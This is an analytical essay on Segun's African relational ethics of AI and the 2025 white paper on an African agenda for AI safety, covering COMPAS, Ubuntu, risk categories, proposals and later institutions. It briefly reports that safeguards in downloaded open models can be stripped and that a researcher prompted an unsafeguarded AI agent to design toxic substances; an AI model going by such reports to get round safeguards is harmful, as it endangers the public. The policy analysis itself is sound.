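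COMPAS is a tool that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than others. Segun's own argument would apply even to an unbiased tool. He defines dignity as the capacity to relate well to others, and says that only another being with that capacity can recognise it. Because a machine lacks this capacity, he argues, courts must not use COMPAS for judgments or even to assess the risk of reoffending. He adds that relying too heavily on a person's past leaves no room for forgiveness, reconciliation and restitution.

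The argument about recognition doesn't prove enough, because a reoffending score isn't an estimate of dignity. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people with a certain record are arrested again within two years (an invented figure). A judge can know this and still treat a defendant with that record as someone capable of friendship and change. She might also use the figure to decide who should get help finding work. Segun's wording is also risky for defendants, because a court that could ask whether someone "possesses dignity" could decide that they don't.

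The point about forgiveness is better, but it applies to people as well as machines. A judge who looks only at old convictions ignores the possibility that a defendant will change, just as COMPAS does. Segun objects to "undue emphasis" on historical data, which seems to allow giving it some weight. On that reading, his argument allows people to use statistics carefully but not to base a decision on a score alone. His flat statement that courts can't use such tools is stronger than his reasons support.

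His last case is targeted advertising. Companies track what people do on their phones and computers, sell the resulting profiles, and use them to make people shop, gamble or scroll for longer. Segun says they treat the user as a commodity and a mere means to profit. This is Kant's language, and a Kantian could make the whole complaint. The relational theory provides a further objection, which is that such advertising does nothing for a person's capacity to commune or for their vitality.

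### AI or the profit motive?

Segun often attributes the danger to "current business motivation", and at other times to the nature of AI itself. The distinction affects what should be done. One way to separate the two causes is to ask how much of each harm would remain if nobody were trying to make a profit. The rough assessment below is not Segun's.

| Case | What Segun objects to | Without the profit motive |
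|---|---|---|
| Data labelling | Poor wages | Much of the harm would go |
| Targeted advertising | Treating users as commodities | Most of the harm would go, apart from political manipulation |
| Hiring software | Passing over qualified people | A public employer could have the same problem |
| Facebook's deletions | Silencing protest | A charity's platform could make the same mistake |
| Police facial recognition | False matches and lack of consent | Little would change, since the police aren't a business |
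| COMPAS | Judging people by past data | Little would change in how courts use the score |

Segun's closing advice, to put human well-being before "corporate greed", would help most with wages and advertising. The remedy in the Facebook case is for people who know Nigeria to test the system before anyone relies on it there. For police and courts, the question is what powers a state should have. *African Data Ethics* (Barrett, Okolo and colleagues, 2025) gives that question more attention than Segun does. Its framework, drawn from 50 documents, includes a principle of challenging power within Africa as well as colonial power. The paper also reports that African governments have shut down the internet and used Chinese technology to watch their citizens. Segun's account of AI as a Western import hardly covers such uses of power by African governments.

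### How African are the values?

Segun warned against the myth of unanimity in 2014, so he has to be careful with the phrase "African ethics". He relies on English-language works from western, southern and eastern Africa, which is consistent with the warning as long as he claims only that their ideas are common among sub-Saharan peoples. He goes beyond that claim when he writes that relational ethics captures "a core value central to African people", or when he describes online content as "non-African", because a young Nigerian who values privacy and independence is no less African than one who doesn't.

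Eke, Nkwo and colleagues reviewed 63 works on responsible AI in Africa in *Whose responsibility?* (2026). They say further progress depends on heeding the same warning. They want African ideas to shape AI, but they refuse to present "African values" as a unified foundation because that would replace one false universal with another. Segun isn't among the writers they reviewed.

Most of this debate is framed in terms of Ubuntu, a word Segun hardly uses in the article, though he draws on many of the same philosophers. In *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022) look to Ubuntu for better terms on which Africans can take part in global AI. *AI inclusivity and the centrality of Africa*, a review from August 2026, confirms that Ubuntu has received particular attention in work on AI ethics.

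Yilma checked whether governments were paying the same attention. The study covers the strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, the only African countries that had published one in English, along with several continental documents. Only Benin's strategy reflected ideas associated with Ubuntu, in a list that included peace and solidarity, but it didn't use the word. Benin is French-speaking, and Segun had set aside writings from French-speaking Africa. The other national strategies mostly relied on international guidelines or contained little about ethics. The African Union's 2024 strategy mentions Ubuntu, but only as something that future guidelines should "respect". Yilma complains that the strategy presents AI as a threat to African values instead of using those values to define AI ethics. The same complaint applies to much of Segun's article, but Yilma does not discuss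 it and cites Segun by name once, for the 2021 introduction.

Yilma also doubts that Ubuntu is clear enough to guide anyone, or widespread enough to be called African. Yilma cites attacks on African migrants in South Africa as evidence that Ubuntu is not widely held even there. That is weak evidence, since people often fail to live by values they hold. The objection about clarity is stronger, because a developer can't do much with the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Metz's theory is somewhat more useful, because a developer can at least ask whether a product helps its users cooperate and look after one another.

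The University of Cape Town's EthicsLab hosted Segun as its guest speaker in June 2025 and praised his framing in *AI Safety in Africa* (2025). It later republished Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), a sceptical essay on Ubuntu. The essay describes a pattern in which writers list the harms of AI, offer Ubuntu as the alternative, and stop before showing that it changes the analysis. It doesn't name Segun, but parts of his article fit the description. Biased hiring, for example, is wrong on almost any theory of fairness, not just Ubuntu. On privacy he still relies mainly on informed consent, while the essay describes relational work that questions consent itself. Data about one person often reveals something about others, such as when someone uploads a list of contacts, so one person's permission can't justify the collection. Some writers therefore propose that communities govern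 data together.

The essay also reports Mensah and van Wynsberghe's feminist criticism that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu can keep women subordinate. This is a serious problem for any ethic of shared identity, and Segun doesn't address it. Another worry is that Ubuntu crowds out other African ideas. *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* argues that bioethics scholars who see Ubuntu as the only African contribution miss a tradition of thinkers who start from movement and encounters with others.

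Segun leaves the question of how developers could build communal values into AI systems to future research, though he began to address it in his 2019 talk. Barrett and colleagues, whose analysis started from six texts including his 2021 introduction, offer a partial answer, which concerns the people around a system more than its code. They recommend that designers routinely consult intended users and seek consensus with them, and that communities manage their data collectively. They also want a reconciliation process after a system causes harm, one that gives power to the people harmed and holds those responsible to account.

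## The African agenda for AI safety

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the United States, Japan, Canada and several other countries soon had institutes for studying the most advanced AI models, but no African country did. In August 2025, Segun and his co-authors published *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, a white paper on the risks that matter most in Africa and what people there should do about them. Its claims are the group's, and Segun's own talks and essays sometimes emphasize different points.

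### Why safety includes social harm

Segun and colleagues include existential risks in AI safety, along with social and technical harm, but their definition covers only "frontier" models, the most advanced ones. They distinguish safety from AI security, which protects models and data from attackers, and from alignment, the technical work of making a system do what people intend.

The authors include social harm mainly because powerful governments increasingly concentrate on technical dangers. If international rules do the same, lost jobs and other economic damage, to which poorer regions are more vulnerable, may get little attention. African governments and foreign donors are also promoting AI as a way to speed up development, so the authors want people to deal with safety as they adopt the technology, not afterwards. They also fear that dependence on American and Chinese technology companies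 will continue the long history of outside powers undermining African sovereignty.

One of their examples shows why the technical and social sides are hard to separate. A diagnostic tool may work well in a hospital with steady electricity but be unsafe in one with frequent power cuts, because it could go down at a critical moment.

The restriction to frontier models fits poorly with the rest of the paper. Many of the paper's cases involve older or simpler systems, such as police cameras and content filters, and some hardly involve AI at all. The Nigerian government's request for access to Twitter's systems so that it could delete posts was ordinary censorship, and the false rumours that led people to attack health workers during an Ebola outbreak between 2018 and 2020 could spread without a language model.

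### Three kinds of risk

The authors took their categories from the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a scientific survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Malicious use means deliberately doing harm with AI. Ugandan police credited facial recognition cameras with helping them arrest more than 836 suspects, but activists worried about a government with a poor human rights record having such cameras. In Ghana, a self-described youth organisation used ChatGPT to write articles and comments meant to influence the presidential election, and OpenAI banned its accounts. The case is good evidence that people try to influence elections with AI, but the paper doesn't show that the effort changed any votes.

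Malfunction is harm caused by a system's technical shortcomings. The authors report that Meta's moderation software wrongly flagged posts in the Middle East and North Africa 77 per cent of the time in 2020, presumably meaning 77 per cent of the posts it flagged. During the Tigray war in Ethiopia, Meta's moderation made the opposite mistake and missed hate speech. Making the filter stricter or looser everywhere would have corrected one error and worsened the other, which supports the authors' view that the underlying problem is a lack of data from the places concerned. Another of their examples, language models' weakness at mathematics, is already out of date.

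Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI, even when it works as intended. Kenya has almost two million digital workers, according to an industry association, and outsourced office work brings Ghana about $200 million. If companies in rich countries automate that work, African countries lose jobs and a way to grow their economies. The paper mentions a chatbot that the telecoms company MTN introduced for customer queries, but doesn't give the number of call-centre jobs it replaced.

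The paper's environmental evidence is less specific to AI. Only 11 African countries have a national policy on electronic waste, the paper notes, and a dump in Accra receives an estimated 15,000 tons of it. The paper also cites a world total of 62 million tonnes in 2022, but that figure includes old phones and refrigerators, and the paper does not estimate how much comes from AI hardware.

Segun and his co-authors classify "external influence" as malicious use, with examples such as Huawei's data centres and a $1 billion plan by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 for Kenya. Dependence on a foreign supplier should be classed as a systemic risk instead, because it can be risky even if the supplier means no harm. The co-authors also say they don't want to label any country a malicious actor.

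The largest omission is the danger that AI systems might escape human control. The authors include existential risk in their definition, and one of their headings mentions "loss of control", but the text under it is about military contractors who use AI without oversight and armed groups who might seize military technology. They don't discuss biological weapons either. They may have thought that other people were already studying these dangers, but they also argue that Africans should have a say in how the world deals with the risks of frontier models because those risks are universal. That argument applies to the catastrophic risks as much as to the others.

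### What the 26.8 per cent measures

The paper's main finding on policy is that only 11 of the 41 African states measured (26.8 per cent) showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The figure comes from the first edition of the GCG's Global Index on Responsible AI, which five of the paper's authors helped to write.

The index's researchers looked for government frameworks, government actions and work by non-state actors, and counted a country if they found evidence of any one of these. A country could therefore be among the 11 solely because of a private organisation's project, so the share of governments that had acted may be lower still. Only Kenya had all three. Its evidence included a digital master plan that called for a future AI strategy, which suggests that the standard wasn't demanding.

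The figure was also nearly two years old when the paper came out. The researchers collected their evidence between November 2021 and November 2023, so it doesn't cover South Africa's draft AI policy framework or the African Union's continental strategy, both from 2024. The sample leaves out 13 of the continent's 54 countries. The Global Center on AI Governance scheduled a second edition of the index, with more than 100,000 new data points, for July 2026.

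The paper also reports that no African country hosted an AI safety institute, although Kenya had joined the international network of such institutes. Governments could build on existing laws, since 36 African countries had data protection laws and 39 had laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. However, enforcing the data protection laws remains a problem, according to the paper.

### The five proposals

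The paper ends with a plan in five parts:

1. Governments should base their AI rules on human rights, protect the people most vulnerable to economic and social harm, and involve affected communities in decisions.
2. An African AI Safety Institute should test locally developed models, study risks in the region and advise on policy. It should also secure enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
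3. Schools, online courses and media campaigns should teach the public what AI is and how to judge material that it may have generated.
4. An early-warning system should detect deepfakes and coordinated disinformation as they spread. Benchmarks, or standard tests, in at least 25 African languages would show how well it works in each.
5. The African Union should hold a yearly forum on AI safety and security. The forum would publish an annual report, draft model regulations and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all the member states.

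The authors give no budget for any of this. They want the institute to be "well-resourced" and hope to raise money from companies and non-profits. Evaluating frontier models would probably be among the institute's most expensive tasks, and they report that Africa hosts less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers.

They are clearest about who would be in charge when they discuss the forum, which the African Union Commission would lead for at least ten years. They note that some countries' safety institutes are part of government and others are independent, but don't choose between the two for Africa. The choice matters because an independent institute could criticise a government that spies on its opponents, while a government institute might get information from companies more easily. They also don't say in what order the work should be done, although they call the plan "five-step"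 at one point.

The more serious problem with the early-warning system is that a government could call its opponents' posts disinformation and use the alerts to silence them. The system would monitor social media, messaging and radio across the continent and alert the authorities, even though the paper's own list of risks begins with governments that might use AI to watch their critics. When Segun presented a similar idea in June 2025, the EthicsLab asked how anyone could build such tools without encouraging surveillance. The paper, published two months later, has no specific safeguard against this. It also doesn't say who would choose the 25 languages, though it warns elsewhere that technology companies could create a new hierarchy by favouring commercially useful languages.

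The forum is the least original proposal. The African Union's 2024 strategy had already called for an annual conference on AI safety and security, and Adams was one of its lead drafters, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025). The white paper adds the ten-year mandate and a list of tasks for the forum.

### Segun's talks and de Vries's objection

In his EthicsLab talk on 18 June 2025, Segun distinguished AI safety from ethics. He said safety concerns whether a system behaves reliably and avoids unintended harm, while ethics concerns whether the system and the society that shapes it are just and inclusive.

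Some audience members suggested the European Union's AI Act as a model for Africa. Segun warned against copying such a law without adapting it. He also said that a law nobody enforces can make people feel protected while the harm continues, so governments need staff who can audit AI systems. He thought AI rules would have to be part of wider data rules covering privacy, ownership and consumer rights.

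In June he also listed five directions for action. Four of them reappeared in the white paper, but the African Union forum replaced the fifth, "enforcement, not just legislation". It isn't known why the list changed. The paper calls for accountability and strong legal safeguards, but the change weakened the plan because the forum, as described, could write model regulations but had no power to enforce them.

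The bioethicist Jantina de Vries raised the main objection to Segun's talk. Although he had separated safety from ethics, his list of safety risks included labour exploitation, human rights and environmental harm, which are long-standing ethical concerns. De Vries asked whether ethics loses its critical force when it becomes part of safety. People may treat political problems as technical ones, or assume that preventing harm is the same as achieving justice.

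The EthicsLab's account records no reply from Segun. The white paper partly answers the objection by saying that a human rights approach makes safety a matter of dignity, equity and justice as well as technology. But that is a statement of intent, and the objection remains strong for systemic risks. A chatbot that replaces call-centre workers may make no mistakes, and a safety institute can't settle who should gain from it or what anyone owes those workers by testing it. The objection is weaker for malfunctions, since a medical tool that fails poor patients is both unsafe and unjust.

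Scott Timcke, one of Segun's co-authors, took a position close to de Vries's at the GCG's webinar on 9 September. "AI safety without justice is just safety for some," he said, according to Research ICT Africa. He wanted any African safety institute to work across borders and asked for AI governance that accounts for labour markets and economic dependence. Segun said at the webinar that Africa's perspective had been missing, probably because developers don't build their models with Africa in mind.

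The webinar also discussed a danger the paper had left out. Darlington Akogo of the Ghanaian company minoHealth AI described research in which he prompted an AI agent, without safeguards, to design toxic substances. He said the results showed a serious potential for misuse and that nobody should wait for an attack before acting.

### The essay on open-source models

Segun had already written about such misuse in an essay for the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *The Global Security Risks of Open-Source AI Models*. It belongs to a blog series for people who develop civilian AI. Ovink explains in *Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security* that many of these developers don't know how others could use their work to threaten peace. The white paper dates the essay to 2025, but Segun seems to have written it in 2024, because he mentions a software release that Google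 had promised for the end of that year.

He uses "open-source models" to mean those whose code or weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and change. He recognises that they are cheap, that researchers can inspect them and that developers can adapt them. But their openness also helps people who want to spread propaganda, deceive victims online, write malicious software or develop weapons. Governments find the models hard to regulate because their developers are scattered across many countries and often nobody is clearly responsible for what users do with them.

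Segun recommends that developers test their models against attack before release and build in safeguards. He also suggests audits, licences and security certificates, and says that developers might restrict access to the most dangerous models or keep them closed. He admits that these measures would be hard to enforce. Someone who has downloaded a model may also be able to remove its built-in safeguards.

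The evidence that open-source models are the problem is mixed. Segun cites a count of more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorists and violent extremists, but adds that they didn't necessarily use open-source models. The white paper repeats the count in a passage on open-source tools and leaves out his qualification. In a note, Segun also lists GPT-3 and GPT-4 as open-source models, although OpenAI never released their weights. But the Ghanaian election case supports his concern. OpenAI could ban the accounts because it ran the model, and no company could have banned people running a downloaded model on their own computers.

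He doesn't consider who would lose most if developers closed their models. African developers who can't afford to train a large model can adapt an open one. The white paper says models adapted with local data are more likely to be accurate and less likely to be biased. Restricting open models could therefore increase Africa's dependence on foreign companies, which Segun and his co-authors want to reduce.

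### The African Hub

The University of Cape Town and the GCG launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security on 28 September 2025. *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (Julius, 2025) describes a three-year plan of research, training and work to influence policy. The Hub's funders are the British foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), where one of the white paper's authors works. According to the IDRC, the Hub is the twelfth laboratory in its AI4D programme in sub-Saharan Africa, and the first to deal mainly with policy and governance.

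Adams leads the Hub with Jonathan Shock, a mathematician at the University of Cape Town. Both helped write the white paper. The GCG presents the Hub as a follow-up to the paper, but it launched only about a month after the paper was published, so the funders had probably decided to support it before publication.

AI4D describes the Hub's safety work as technical solutions that make systems reliable, and its security work as defence against malicious attacks. These descriptions are much narrower than the white paper's definition and give some support to de Vries's fear that safety will turn political questions into technical ones. The Hub's main project so far suggests otherwise, because its researchers meet community organisations to classify and record the harm AI does to women and girls, and look for gaps in existing policies. The white paper had listed such harm, including deepfakes meant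 to humiliate women in politics and journalism, among the malicious uses of AI.

The university's AI Initiative, which runs the Hub with the GCG, lists a 2026 master's fellowship in AI governance and "harm mapping" in the news on its page *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (2025). The same list includes a June 2026 report on a workshop for the African Compute Initiative, through which universities will share computing power. This could eventually help with the shortage of computing power that makes it hard for African researchers to evaluate frontier models.

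### The institute and the forum in late 2026

Nobody appears to have founded the African AI Safety Institute by late 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), Shock and the GCG's Mark Gaffley joined a discussion in India in February where speakers still described African safety institutes as something to build. The Hub does some of the research the white paper proposed for an institute, but it is a university laboratory, and there is no sign that African governments have asked it to test models.

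Segun's colleagues may also have become less keen on creating new bodies. In a 2026 submission to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the African Observatory on Responsible AI complained that African initiatives often start from nothing, run out of money and collapse. The Observatory did not rule out a new continental organisation for AI governance, but it generally preferred to strengthen and connect existing ones. These concerns are relevant to the institute, whose proposed budget is unknown.

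Work on the literacy proposal has begun on a small scale. The GCG planned a free online course on responsible AI for 200 people and accepted more than 1,000. The need is far greater, since around two-thirds of the 3,095 South Africans the GCG surveyed had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means.

The African Union has come closer to creating the forum. Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Union's Assembly decided in February 2026 to hold an annual AI for Africa Conference, after a first one in Cape Town in September 2025. But the conference covers AI in general, and there is no indication that it will have the white paper's ten-year safety mandate or publish a yearly safety report.

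The Union has discussed security separately. Its Peace and Security Council held a ministerial meeting on AI on 16 April, recorded in the Council's *Communiqué* (2026). In November the Council met its European Union counterpart in Addis Ababa, and the governance of AI in peace and security was one of four priorities, according to allAfrica (2026). Amani Africa's *From Optimism to AI Realism* (2026) warns that AI policy could become fragmented across the Union's bodies, a problem that a single standing forum would have addressed.
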